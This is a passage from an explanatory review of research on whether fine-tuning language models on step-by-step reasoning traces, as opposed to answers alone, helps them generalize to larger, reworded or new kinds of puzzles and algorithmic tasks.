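Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, later removed even the logarithm, proving that with traces the number of examples need not depend on $T$. With answers alone, they found that the number can grow at essentially any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class of rules, so traces offer no standard saving. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the best possible rate for binary tokens with a simple method that trains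 several models on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by vote. They also point to a proof that a single model that fits all the traces can need the extra factor of $\log T$, and ordinary fine-tuning produces a single model.

The larger benefit of traces may be in computing time. If the class of rules is finite, answers alone are enough to identify a good rule with a number of examples that does not depend on $T$, but finding that rule can take too much computation to be practical. Joshi and colleagues showed this for a rule that takes a weighted vote of the last $d$ bits. A standard algorithm finds suitable weights quickly from traces, but no efficient algorithm exists for learning the rule from answers alone if common cryptographic assumptions hold.

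All these guarantees assume that some rule in the class generates every training trace exactly. A solver with fixed tie-breaking can meet this condition if the model can work out each line from the problem and the lines before it. Random tie-breaking violates the condition, and a solver that does much of its work without writing it down may too. The guarantees also assume that the test problems come from the same source as the training problems. Two rules that agree on every three-person Knights and Knaves puzzle may disagree on puzzles with eight people, and the theory doesn't show that training will produce the rule that still works. Even on problems from the same source, a model may reach the correct answer without producing a correct trace, as *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) points out.

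### New combinations of familiar facts

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied generalization beyond fresh instances in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. For example, if Ann works for Acme and Acme is based in Leeds, a two-hop question asks where Ann's employer is based. The answer-only target is "Leeds", and the trace is "Acme, Leeds". A program can generate both from the table of facts.

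The training set contained each fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in its two-hop questions. The out-of-distribution test consisted of questions that combined two of these held-out facts. Without traces, the model learned to answer new questions about the other 95% only after training far beyond the point where it fitted the training set, and it never learned to answer the out-of-distribution questions, even after millions of steps. With traces, it was almost perfect on new questions about the 95% after about 4,000 steps and improved greatly on the out-of-distribution questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) puts its accuracy on the latter at nearly 100%.

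The explanation is that the model has a fixed number of layers. An answer-only model has to find Acme in its lower layers and then look up Acme's city in the remaining layers, where it may never have needed that fact. A model that writes "Acme" first can start the second lookup from the bottom layer, just as it does for a single fact. Yao and colleagues traced the computation inside the trained models and found two separate stages, one for each written step.

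They also give a bound on the error. It assumes that the test set mixes familiar and new combinations with no overlap, and that training has already dealt with the familiar ones:

$$\text{error}^2 \le \frac{2R^2\alpha}{N}\Big[D\big(P_{\text{new}}(C|X)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(C|X)\big) + \mathbb{E}_C\, D\big(P_{\text{new}}(Y|X,C)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(Y|X,C)\big)\Big].$$

$X$ is the question, $C$ is the written step, and $Y$ is the answer. $N$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ is the share of new combinations in the test set, and $R$ is a constant that limits how much the loss varies. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution. Error here means the gap between performance on training data and on test data.

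The formula splits the problem into finding the step and using it, but it does not by itself prove that traces help, because by the chain rule for this divergence, the sum in brackets is never smaller than the divergence for the answer alone. Traces help because both parts are assumed to be already familiar, which the training set guarantees by including every individual fact.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training* (2025), models trained on one-hop and two-hop questions could not answer three-hop questions, although these required only one more lookup. They succeeded when the researchers split each question into two overlapping two-hop questions or added some three-hop examples to the training set. The models had learned to combine new facts in a familiar pattern but did not extend the pattern themselves, so in the procedure reading they had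 learned a procedure of fixed length.

Wrong final answers in the traces did little harm when they affected fewer than 20% of the two-hop examples. Errors in both hops were much more harmful, even at rates of 5% and 10%.

### Imitating a search procedure

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) studied what happens when the source of the traces can do more than the model that imitates it. They wrapped a search procedure around a small model, trained a second model of the same size (the student) on the logs, and then tested the student by itself. The logs are a hybrid of rule-generated and model-written traces, because the small model proposes moves and a program decides what to do with them and records the search.

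The experiments used two tasks. The first was to write Dyck strings of 64 brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. The strings used four types of bracket, and the out-of-distribution test reversed how common each type was. The second task was Sokoban on a five-by-five grid with one box and up to three walls, where the out-of-distribution puzzles tended to have longer solutions. The model had two layers and about 0.68 million parameters, and it first learned from correct solutions without any search.

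One procedure, VGB, backtracks probabilistically. After each proposed move, it estimates the model's chance of finishing successfully, and if the move has lowered that chance, it may take the move back. If the chance falls from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, VGB takes the move back with probability 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The other procedure, A\*, logs its search much as Lehnert and colleagues' program does, but considers only the model's two most probable moves at each point.

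The A\* procedure solved 99% of the in-distribution Sokoban puzzles and 98% of the out-of-distribution ones. Students trained from scratch on the logs did worse than the original model without any search. Students that started from the original model and trained on a mixture of logs and plain solutions performed about as well as they had before training, well below the A\* procedure. Gai and colleagues then varied one fine-tuning factor at a time.

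| What they varied | Range | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plain solutions in the mixture | 0–100% | With VGB, rapid gains up to about 30%, then almost none |
| Training iterations | 3,000–8,000 | A few percentage points |
| Number of logs | 1,000–20,000 | Barely any |
| Share of out-of-distribution puzzles behind the logs | 0–75% | Slightly better on such puzzles, but about as far below the procedure |

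Four versions of the VGB log and four random seeds for training from scratch made no important difference either. This is good evidence that the problem was not simply too little data or training time, at least within those ranges. However, the comparison was uneven because during evaluation VGB could estimate the chance of success at each point from 1,000 sampled completions, while the student had to decide when to backtrack without that computation. Even a student that had learned the rule perfectly would have lacked the estimates needed to apply it.

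Larger students did better. The researchers trained students of up to several million parameters on the same logs. With VGB on Sokoban, the largest students outperformed the procedure on both kinds of puzzle. With A\*, the gap shrank from 65 to 13 percentage points. Lehnert and colleagues' successful Sokoban model was far larger, at 45 million parameters.

A simpler procedure also helped, though the student's gains were small. When a checker flags a wrong bracket, the program deletes the last four tokens and the model generates again from that point. A student of the original size learned to trigger these deletions itself. The best student wrote valid in-distribution strings 97.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the original model alone and 99.6% for the procedure with a perfect checker. Out of distribution, the same student reached 67.7%, compared with 65.0% for the original model and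 87.3% for the procedure.

Longer traces worked best in a third task, arithmetic modulo 11 with 20 operations. A rule determined every step, so the traces were rule-generated. The researchers trained three-layer models to write the first $L$ steps and then the answer. For comparison, a program sampled 16 candidates for each next step and kept one that matched the correct solution. Models trained on short traces did far worse without this help, but accuracy jumped between $L = 18$ and $L = 19$, and from 19 on the models matched the assisted version. After 18 written steps, two operations remain, and the model apparently could not do both in a single step.

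### The reachability argument

Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem about deciding whether a path leads from a vertex $s$ to a vertex $t$ in a network of $N$ vertices with one-way connections. Breadth-first search keeps a list of the vertices it has reached and repeatedly checks whether a connection leads from one of them to a new vertex. It needs at most $N^2$ checks, and each is a simple table lookup that a very weak model can perform.

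A student that has to answer from the whole network faces a much harder problem. Reachability is complete for NL, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess, so every problem in NL has a simple translation into a reachability problem. If even one problem in NL lies outside TC0, as complexity theorists widely believe, then reachability does too, and no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer every reachability question immediately.

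A short trace still leaves the student limited to TC0. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are only $n$ possible traces of $\log_2 n$ tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and accept if one is valid and ends in "yes", which adds just two levels of depth.

The theorem applies only loosely to the experiments. It covers traces whose length grows logarithmically, but the A\* students generated entire search logs, and a transformer with enough written steps can represent breadth-first search. The theorem also applies to students of every polynomial size, so it does not explain why making a student several times larger closed the gap on small Sokoban grids. Larger networks are often both more expressive and easier to train, so it is unclear whether the small students could not represent the search or training failed to find it.

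### The same gap in competition mathematics

In their last set of experiments, Gai and colleagues used a pretrained language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. Here the procedure calls the model many times in a tree. Each call at the bottom attempts the problem, and each call above reads several earlier solutions and writes a new one. All the reasoning in these traces is model-written, and the researchers kept only the traces that ended in a correct answer.

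The model alone solved about 31% of the 500 test problems. The largest tree, with 85 calls, reached 43.6%, while students trained to write out a whole tree in one continuous text levelled off at about 36%. The students recovered most of the gain from small trees. As the trees grew, only the tree procedure kept improving, and when students were trained on trees of depth three, their accuracy collapsed. Adjusting more of the model's parameters during fine-tuning added only 2.2 percentage points.

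A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the procedure built on the smaller model. Gai and colleagues take this to support their view that the student needs more capacity. But a larger pretrained model is usually better at mathematics to begin with, so its score does not show that it learned to carry out the tree search.

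## Tests on reworded, altered and harder puzzles of the trained kind

Theory can establish what a transformer can compute with written steps, but experiments are needed to find out whether a model fine-tuned on puzzles of one wording and size can solve puzzles of another. Xie and colleagues tested this on Knights and Knaves puzzles by changing their logic, wording and number of islanders.

They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama3-8B and GPT4o-mini. In each run, they used puzzles with the same number of people, usually 1,000 puzzles, and trained the model either on the answers alone or on traces from their Reasoner program followed by the answers. The main test set had 100 new puzzles for each number of people from two to eight.

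### A score for memorization

A model may solve a training puzzle simply because it remembers the answer. To detect this, Xie and colleagues altered each puzzle slightly and checked whether the model could still solve it. Their memorization score for a set of puzzles is

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency ratio}).$$

Accuracy is the share of original puzzles that the model solves. The consistency ratio is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after they are altered. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 60 of those 90 once they are altered, the ratio is 60/90, or about 0.67. The score is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.30, which means the model can solve 30 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

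The memorization score also goes up when a model is merely unreliable. Before any fine-tuning, Llama3-8B solved 28% of the two-person test puzzles, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and its memorization score was 0.27 when one statement was changed. The puzzles were newly generated, so the model was probably guessing rather than remembering. Changing a statement always changes the solution, so a model that guesses correctly and then repeats its answer gets the altered puzzle wrong and appears to have memorized the original.

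Comparing training puzzles with unseen puzzles of the same size removes most of this problem. After fine-tuning, scores reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles and were generally lower on unseen puzzles of that size. Some of the training accuracy therefore came from memorization, whether or not the fine-tuning data included traces.

The models also got better at the altered puzzles. As training went on, the consistency ratio tended to rise along with the memorization score. A higher ratio lowers the score at a given accuracy, but both can rise if accuracy rises quickly enough. If accuracy goes from 0.4 to 0.9 while the ratio goes from 0.25 to 0.5, the score still climbs from 0.30 to 0.45.

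### Altered statements and flipped roles

Xie and colleagues altered the logic of puzzles by changing either part of an islander's statement or the whole statement. In one puzzle, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave," and Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Changing "knave" to "knight" in Oliver's statement makes both of them knights. Xie and colleagues also made four changes that keep the logic the same: unusual names, a different order of statements, other names for the roles (such as saint and sinner), and flipped roles, where knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

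Except when roles were flipped, memorization scores were higher when a puzzle's logic changed than when only its text did. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can solve reworded puzzles. This is weak evidence for training puzzles, because rewording doesn't change the solution and a remembered answer would usually still be right, whereas a change of logic requires a new answer.

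The failures were also partly predictable. Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features such as word counts and length to predict which three-person training puzzles GPT4o-mini would still solve after one part of a statement was changed. The best version ranked a puzzle the model still solved above one it failed about 79% of the time when the model had been trained on traces and 63% when it had been trained on answers, compared with 50% by chance.

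Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the roles were flipped. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. A model that does this is in effect solving a different puzzle, so even flawless reasoning would rarely produce the answer marked correct. The association could come from pretraining, but fine-tuning may have strengthened it, because the training puzzles all defined knights and knaves in the same way and the models could reduce the loss without using the definition. These runs cannot separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

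### Traces against answers alone

The clearest comparison between training on traces and training on answers comes from GPT4o-mini, trained for five epochs on eight-person puzzles. The table gives its accuracy on new puzzles of each size.

| Training data | 2 people | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 42% | 34% | 17% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 answers | 80% | 71% | 56% | 48% | 40% | 28% | 26% |
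| 1,000 traces | 61% | 73% | 67% | 53% | 44% | 36% | 31% |
| 10,000 answers | 88% | 92% | 86% | 86% | 68% | 64% | 52% |
| 10,000 traces | 12% | 78% | 94% | 98% | 96% | 88% | 84% |

With 1,000 training puzzles, training on traces improved accuracy on puzzles of the trained size by only five percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance on 100 test puzzles. With 10,000 training puzzles, the gap was 32 points, and training on traces also gave better results on puzzles of four to seven people, sizes that did not appear in training.

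Those puzzles are smaller than the trained ones. On larger puzzles, traces made no visible difference. After training on 1,000 three-person puzzles, GPT4o-mini solved 14% of eight-person puzzles if it had trained on traces and 16% if it had trained on answers. Both figures are well above the 1% it solved before training, so something carried over to larger puzzles. Xie and colleagues did not train on 10,000 small puzzles, so it is unknown whether more traces would have helped there too.

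Llama3-8B could not learn the traces well from 1,000 puzzles or fewer, possibly because it is too small for such long targets. It did learn from answers, and solved 87% of three-person puzzles after five epochs of training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles.

Training on answers alone teaches a surprising amount, which weakens any argument that a gain on new puzzles must come from the written steps. GPT4o-mini's 52% on eight-person puzzles cannot be guessing, because each puzzle has 256 possible answers. The result is also consistent with the theoretical limits on answering immediately, which apply as inputs grow without bound. Eight islanders may be few enough for the model to handle without writing out the steps.

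Xie and colleagues looked for further signs that answer-only training taught the logic. They trained GPT4o-mini on five-person puzzles and varied the share with wrong answers. Accuracy on new five-person puzzles rose by 40 percentage points when every training answer was correct and by 9 when half were wrong, but fell by 15 when all were wrong. The model evidently learned from the link between puzzles and answers, not just from the layout of an answer.

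They also trained a classifier to tell correct from incorrect conclusions using Llama3-8B's internal activations. With activations from the best layer, it was right about 95–97% of the time after the model's answer-only training, compared with at most about 90% before. This result is less persuasive because they tested the classifier on the same examples they had fitted it to.

The version of the study published in December 2025 adds Zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to fill a grid of houses and their attributes. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 puzzles, then altered training puzzles by swapping two values in each solution and updating the clues to match. The model failed many of the altered puzzles but could solve unseen puzzles of several sizes. This is the same mixture of memorization and generalization found with Knights and Knaves. The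 model trained on answers alone, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of training on traces.

### The model that could not stop

In the table, the model trained on 10,000 traces solved 84% of eight-person puzzles but only 12% of two-person puzzles, which are much easier. Its accuracy on two-person puzzles fell with further training, from 26% after three epochs to 16% after four and 12% after five.

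Xie and colleagues show a failure on a puzzle in which Logan says that Logan is a knight, and Olivia says that if Olivia is a knight, then so is Logan. The model assumed that Logan was a knight, then that Olivia was too, and found no contradiction either time. That solved the puzzle, but instead of stating the conclusion, the model kept repeating that there was no contradiction in one claim or the other.

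Both assumptions were sensible and both checks were correct. The model seems to have learned the individual steps without a general rule for when to stop. No training trace ended after two islanders, so the model could have relied on the usual length of a trace instead of checking whether anyone was left. A person who understood the procedure would not make this mistake, but a model that had copied only the look of the traces would be unlikely to solve 98% of five-person puzzles. Mixing puzzle sizes in training might prevent the mistake, though Xie and colleagues used one size at a time.

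A similar collapse can occur without training on traces. Llama3-8B, trained only on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, solved 75% of two-person puzzles after two epochs and none after twenty. Long training on puzzles of a single size can apparently make a model worse at easier ones, whether or not it writes out steps.

### Renamed moves in Sokoban

The trouble with flipped roles raises the question of whether a model that fails on new wording can no longer solve the puzzle or is just ignoring the instructions. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a way to distinguish the two while following up the comparison by Chu and colleagues in which SFT coped badly with changed instructions.

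Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban puzzles with one box on a six-by-six grid. A program generated the answer-only data by solving the puzzles with breadth-first search. Each of the 3,981 training examples paired a position with the next move (up, down, left or right). At test time, the researchers renamed the moves and explained the new names in the prompt, for example that 1 means up and 2 means down.

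Early in training, the models could still handle the new names, but their success rate later fell to zero. Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" environment, where the prompt specifies numbers but the game accepts only the original words. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, close to its 98% on ordinary ones, and Llama solved 90%. The models could still find the right moves, but they gave them in the old vocabulary regardless of the prompt.

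The researchers attribute this to the fixed prompt, since the instructions never changed in training and the models could learn the task without using them. To test this, the researchers replaced the four moves with random words in each training example and defined those words in the prompt. The table shows the success rates for Qwen.

| Training data | Original puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Moves renamed as random symbols | Ten-by-ten grid | Two boxes | Both harder changes | Fake environment |
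|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 98% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% | 93% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 84% | 53% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| Traces | 100% | 80% | 22% | 53% | 57% | 28% | 3% |
| Traces, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 74% | 58% | 40% | 0% |

Varied prompts almost eliminated the failures on renamed moves, but without traces they did not help with harder puzzles. Traces helped on puzzles with two boxes, but on the larger grid Qwen did worse when trained on traces than on answers, unless the researchers also varied the prompts. Llama's results on renamed moves were similar. When trained on traces with a fixed prompt, it solved 43% of puzzles with numbered moves and still solved 32% in the fake environment, so writing out its reasoning did not stop it from reverting to the old words.

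Lin and colleagues produced these traces by training another model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on each task, sampling 16 attempts per problem and keeping the correct ones. The traces may therefore reflect habits that Qwen3-8B acquired through RL, and a solver's log might not have the same effect. The results on renamed moves after answer-only training are more directly relevant to rule-generated data, because a search program supplied the training targets. A program that writes traces could also easily choose new words for every puzzle.

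The second task was General Points, in which a player combines four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. Llama trained on answers solved 71% of ordinary problems and none when these cards counted as 7, but it scored 68% in the fake version that kept the old value. Qwen was the exception, solving 25% of problems with the value 7 and only 1% in the fake version, so the fixed prompt does not fully explain its errors.

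Traces made much more difference in the card game than in Sokoban. Llama trained on traces with a fixed prompt solved 93% of problems in which the face cards counted as 7. It also solved 80% of problems that included numbers from 14 to 19, compared with 2% after answer-only training. The gain was smaller with five cards instead of four, from 1% to 18%. Perhaps writing out the value of each card made the model more likely to use the instructions, whereas in Sokoban it could plan a move and still name it in the old way.

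Lin and colleagues also tried penalizing large departures from a model's original parameters or predictions. This helped somewhat with changed instructions, though less than varied prompts did, and could make the model worse at harder puzzles. For their main results, they reported the version of each model with the best average across the test conditions, excluding the fake one. The figures are therefore somewhat optimistic, because someone training a model for unknown changes could not use those test results to choose a version, but the difference between 0% and 93% is much too large for this to explain.

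### Larger puzzles and longer inputs

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multi-step tasks, with and without written reasoning. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, the model solved problems like those in training but failed on larger ones. In 2024, Hu and colleagues tried rule-following fine-tuning, which puts the rules in the prompt and trains a model to recite and apply them step by step. They trained on single tasks, such as addition, and reported that the method worked better on longer numbers than ordinary scratchpads did.

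More recent work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the puzzle. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) used breadth-first search to find the shortest solutions to four puzzles. They trained small models on sizes 1 to 7 to predict the next position from the current position and the goal, then tested them on sizes 8 to 10. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was legal and the model reached the goal.

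In Block World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters solved 97% of new puzzles of the trained sizes and 81% of larger ones. It failed on all the larger Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, it solved 0.1%, all of which started at the goal.

These failures are weak evidence about extrapolation, because the model had hardly learned the three puzzles. It solved only one of nine new Tower of Hanoi puzzles at the trained sizes, the one that took a single move, and no River Crossing puzzles. There were only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles at the trained sizes, including those held back for validation.

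Block World was the easiest case. A block is free to move if it is on top of its stack, while a move in River Crossing has to satisfy a safety rule for everyone involved. The larger Block World puzzles also didn't take many more moves to solve, averaging about 9 compared with about 6 at the trained sizes. If errors are independent, an 81% success rate over 9 moves corresponds to about 97.7% per move. At that rate, a model would complete the 127 moves of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi only about 5% of the time, even if it had learned the rule equally well.

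### The size of each step

A trace can divide a longer problem into familiar pieces, making it more like the problems in training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, tested this with traces in a fixed format that follows the rules of each task. One task was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest rising sequence one can pick from a list of numbers without changing their order. In the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the longest such sequences have three numbers, as in 3, 4, 5.

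The trace goes through the list and records the length of the best subsequence ending at each number, so the model never has to search the whole list in one step. For the first four numbers, these lengths are 1, 1, 2 and 2. When the trace reaches 5, it copies the relevant earlier lengths, adds one to the largest to get 3, and updates the best result so far from 2 to 3.

In the other tasks, a model had to count the ways to move along a path with some positions blocked, or recover equations from the values of their variables and then use them. The table shows accuracy on the changed problems, with accuracy on the trained kind in brackets.

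| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Answers alone | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest increasing subsequence | 4 and 16 numbers | 10 numbers | 14% (97%) | 75% (99.5%) |
| Path counting | 20 and 40 positions | 30 positions | 21% (83%) | 81% (100%) |
| Equations, first setting | One combination of variables and equations | Another combination | 2% (39%) | 96% (100%) |
| Equations, second setting | One combination of variables and equations | Another combination | 13% (49%) | 91% (95%) |

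If anything, the scoring favoured answer-only training, because models trained on traces had to get the intermediate values right as well as the answer. Increasing the answer-only data to as many as 10 million examples did not close the gap, and accuracy on the changed subsequence and path problems stayed at about 30%.

Wang and colleagues also removed steps at random from the traces. Models trained on traces that kept at least 70% of the steps did better on changed problems than models trained only on answers, but keeping only 30–50% hurt performance. A missing step forces the model to combine two or more operations, and the model may learn a shortcut that works only at the trained lengths.

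In the first two tasks, however, the new lengths lay between the trained ones. A model trained on lists of 16 numbers has already handled every position in a list of 10, so these results do not show that it could handle a list of 30. Both tasks used small transformers trained from scratch. The equation tasks were closer to ordinary fine-tuning because they used a pretrained language model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but the answer-only model had barely learned the original equation problems.

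### Traces modelled on a Turing machine

The strongest positive evidence on inputs longer than those in training comes from *The Imitation Game*, by Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They modelled their traces on a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads a symbol from a tape, writes another and moves along the tape according to fixed rules. A Python program solves each problem and adds a line to the trace as it executes each step, so the traces are entirely rule-generated.

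The format requires the program to write out every pass through a loop in order, with only one basic operation in each step. Before each operation, the trace must also copy the values it needs from earlier in the text. When adding two long numbers, for example, a model would write down the two digits and the carry before writing their sum. Copying the values first separates finding them from calculating with them, which matters more as the text grows and the values are further back. The traces that Wang and colleagues used also repeat earlier values where the model needs them.

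Hua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 18 tasks from eight classes of algorithm. For each task, they generated 100,000 training problems in each of three length ranges. To test extrapolation, they trained on only the shortest range, and in some tasks the test inputs were 5 to 10 times longer than the training inputs. On addition of large numbers, accuracy was 97% in the short range, 92.5% in the medium range and 86.5% in the long range. A method that labels digits with position markers fell from 57% to 24%, and one that writes the digits in reverse order scored at most 39.5% in any range.

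The researchers removed the requirements one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives accuracy in the longest range for one task from each of four classes.

| Trace format | Simulation | Enumeration | Greedy choice | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.6% | 36.8% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Steps combine several operations | 73.6% | 69.0% | 16.0% | 61.0% |
| Loops not fully written out | 75.4% | 58.8% | 11.2% | 74.2% |
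| Values not copied first | 88.0% | 63.6% | 30.8% | 74.8% |
| All three requirements | 90.0% | 92.6% | 62.0% | 71.8% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that removing any of the three sharply reduces performance on long inputs. The results on the greedy and enumeration tasks support this. But copying the values first hardly mattered in the simulation task, and in dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems, two of the reduced formats did slightly better than the full one. Small, complete steps usually helped, but no single format was best for every task.

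Traces containing only the three required elements worked just as well as traces with the usual conversational narration. In this case, at least, the benefit came from how the steps divided the computation, not from their resemblance to human thinking.

The evaluation covered only final answers, which one language model extracted and another judged. High accuracy on much longer inputs is hard to explain without some working procedure, but it does not show that each written step was correct. Each experiment also covers only one task, so the results show how far a procedure extends within a task, not whether it transfers to others. Later research on rule-following training over many tasks addresses transfer.

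### A contrary result in addition

A student project for a Stanford course fine-tuned two small pretrained models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, on addition problems. Models trained on traces written by a program did well on numbers of the trained lengths, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer numbers. Models trained on answers alone extrapolated much better. This is the opposite of what the studies above suggest, and it also conflicts with the early scratchpad experiments by Nye and colleagues, in which answer-only models failed completely on longer numbers.

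The errors suggest why, since the small models usually correctly added the digits they had written but lost track of which digits came next. Given two six-digit numbers, the smaller model skipped two columns and stopped after four steps. The longest numbers in its training set had four digits. It had learned to add a column but not to work through all the columns, much as the looping model had learned to test assumptions but not when to finish.

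The project deserves limited weight because it tested one task on two very small models, with fewer than 20,000 training problems each, and the larger trace-trained model was probably overfitted. Hua and colleagues used a model about twenty times larger than the larger of these and at least five times as many problems. The project is still a useful warning that correct steps do not guarantee extrapolation. If a model cannot reliably find the next digit, writing out a trace gives it more chances to make a mistake.

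### Why size and wording need separate tests

A model can solve larger puzzles than it was trained on and still fail when the puzzles are reworded, so rewording is not always the easier test. In Sokoban, after answer-only training with a fixed prompt, Qwen2.5-7B solved 64% of puzzles on the larger grid but none of the original-sized puzzles once the moves had new names. The drop to zero looked like format imitation, but the fake environment showed that the model could still solve the puzzles, though its ability to do so was tied to particular words.

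The gap can also be reversed, with higher accuracy on altered puzzles than on harder ones. Trained on varied prompts without traces, the same model solved 89% of puzzles with numbered moves but only 9% of those with a larger grid and two boxes.

There is now fairly strong evidence that models trained on rule-generated traces can extend a procedure to harder puzzles, provided that the steps are small and the model is large enough to learn them. There is less evidence that they can handle changes in wording. Hua and colleagues varied the phrasing of questions in their long-input experiments but did not redefine terms at test time, while Lin and colleagues redefined terms but used model-written traces. Tests that flip the roles in Knights and Knaves come closest to combining redefined terms with rule-generated traces, and even models trained on a solver's steps mostly failed them.

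## Tests on new kinds of problem

A model that solves larger or reworded Knights and Knaves puzzles may still have learned to solve only that kind of puzzle. Evidence of transfer has to come from kinds of problem that were absent from training, and some of these differ more from the training problems than others do.

### What makes a family new

A new family of problems can share vocabulary with the one used in training. A puzzle about which of three witnesses is lying may use many of the same words as Knights and Knaves but have different rules. Families can also share sub-steps. Adding up the digits of a number and reversing a list are different tasks, but both need a loop that handles each item once and then stops. Other families share only a strategy. Countdown and a physics exam have no rules in common, but trying an option, checking it and going back can help with both.

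A gain on a new kind of problem is stronger evidence of general reasoning when the problem has less in common with those used in training. A fair test also needs a comparison model that had the same training except for the traces and can format its answers correctly. Some very large gains shrink to a few points under those conditions.

### Shared sub-steps

Some of the fine-tuned models described above could carry out a step but did not stop at the right point. *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on many repetitive tasks improves its performance on tasks outside the training set.

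Hu and colleagues assembled 88 tasks, 74 of them from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They wrote scripts that generate problems of any length and annotated each task in the format used in earlier rule-following fine-tuning on single tasks. The rule is usually a short Python program, and the target text records how each line changes the variables. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 310,000 examples from 76 tasks, with lengths from 1 to 15. They held out the other 12 tasks, eight from LeetCode and four from a number-processing benchmark that was not used in the first training set.

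In a second stage, the models were trained on 5,000 examples of one held-out task, with lengths from 1 to 5, and then tested on lengths of up to 30. The comparison models skipped the first stage and were trained on the same short problems, using answers alone, ordinary scratchpads or rule-following traces. The 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through the first stage lost accuracy more slowly than the comparison models as the problems got longer. The 32-billion-parameter model lost hardly any accuracy, even at length 30.

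The held-out tasks were therefore no longer new by the time of the test. The experiment shows that practice on other procedures helps a model extend a new one, but not that the model can solve the new one without training on it. Hu and colleagues came closer to showing this in a test with one worked example in the prompt and no training on the task. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained for this version with 100,000 added examples whose rules combined 22 hand-written code snippets at random, did much better on the LeetCode tasks than the original Qwen model. Part of the gain could still come from familiarity with the layout, which the original model had never practised.

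Wrong loop counts caused a significant share of the errors, and the first stage made the counts much more accurate, so a good part of what carried over was probably the ability to keep count. On the one task where the researchers rewrote the rules in ordinary English, the advantage remained at lengths 12 to 30, so it did not depend on particular Python statements. An earlier study of rule-following fine-tuning, *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), suggested that rule following may be a form of learning to learn. Its evidence was that a model with 70 billion parameters learned as much from 20,000 addition examples as one with 7 billion did from 150,000.

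Tracking variables is another sub-step that many problems share. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents TracePile, a collection of 2.6 million step-by-step accounts of programs running. About 1.2 million come from programs that solve mathematics problems, 0.9 million from 30 textbook algorithms and 0.5 million from programming competitions.

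The language model Qwen2.5-72B wrote the traces. For the algorithms, a program compared the intermediate states in each trace with a log of the real execution and discarded any that did not match. For mathematics, it compared only the final result.

In their most informative experiments, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on TracePile and then on Tulu 3, a general collection of instructions and responses. They trained the comparison model on Tulu 3 alone. The last column of the table shows the result when they left out the part of TracePile closest to the test (the mathematics programs, the competition programs or the textbook algorithms).

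| Average score on | Tulu 3 only | TracePile, then Tulu 3 | Without the closest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (11 tests) | 60.0% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| Code (2 tests) | 20.6% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Algorithms (3 tests) | 30.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% |
| Logic and general knowledge (4 tests) | 37.6% | 38.9% | no such part |

The last column is the best measure of transfer. Without the mathematics programs, the gain in mathematics shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6. When the corresponding programs were left out for algorithms and code, about 28% of the gain on algorithms and 43% of the gain on code remained. These figures may be slightly too low, because leaving out a part also makes the training set smaller.

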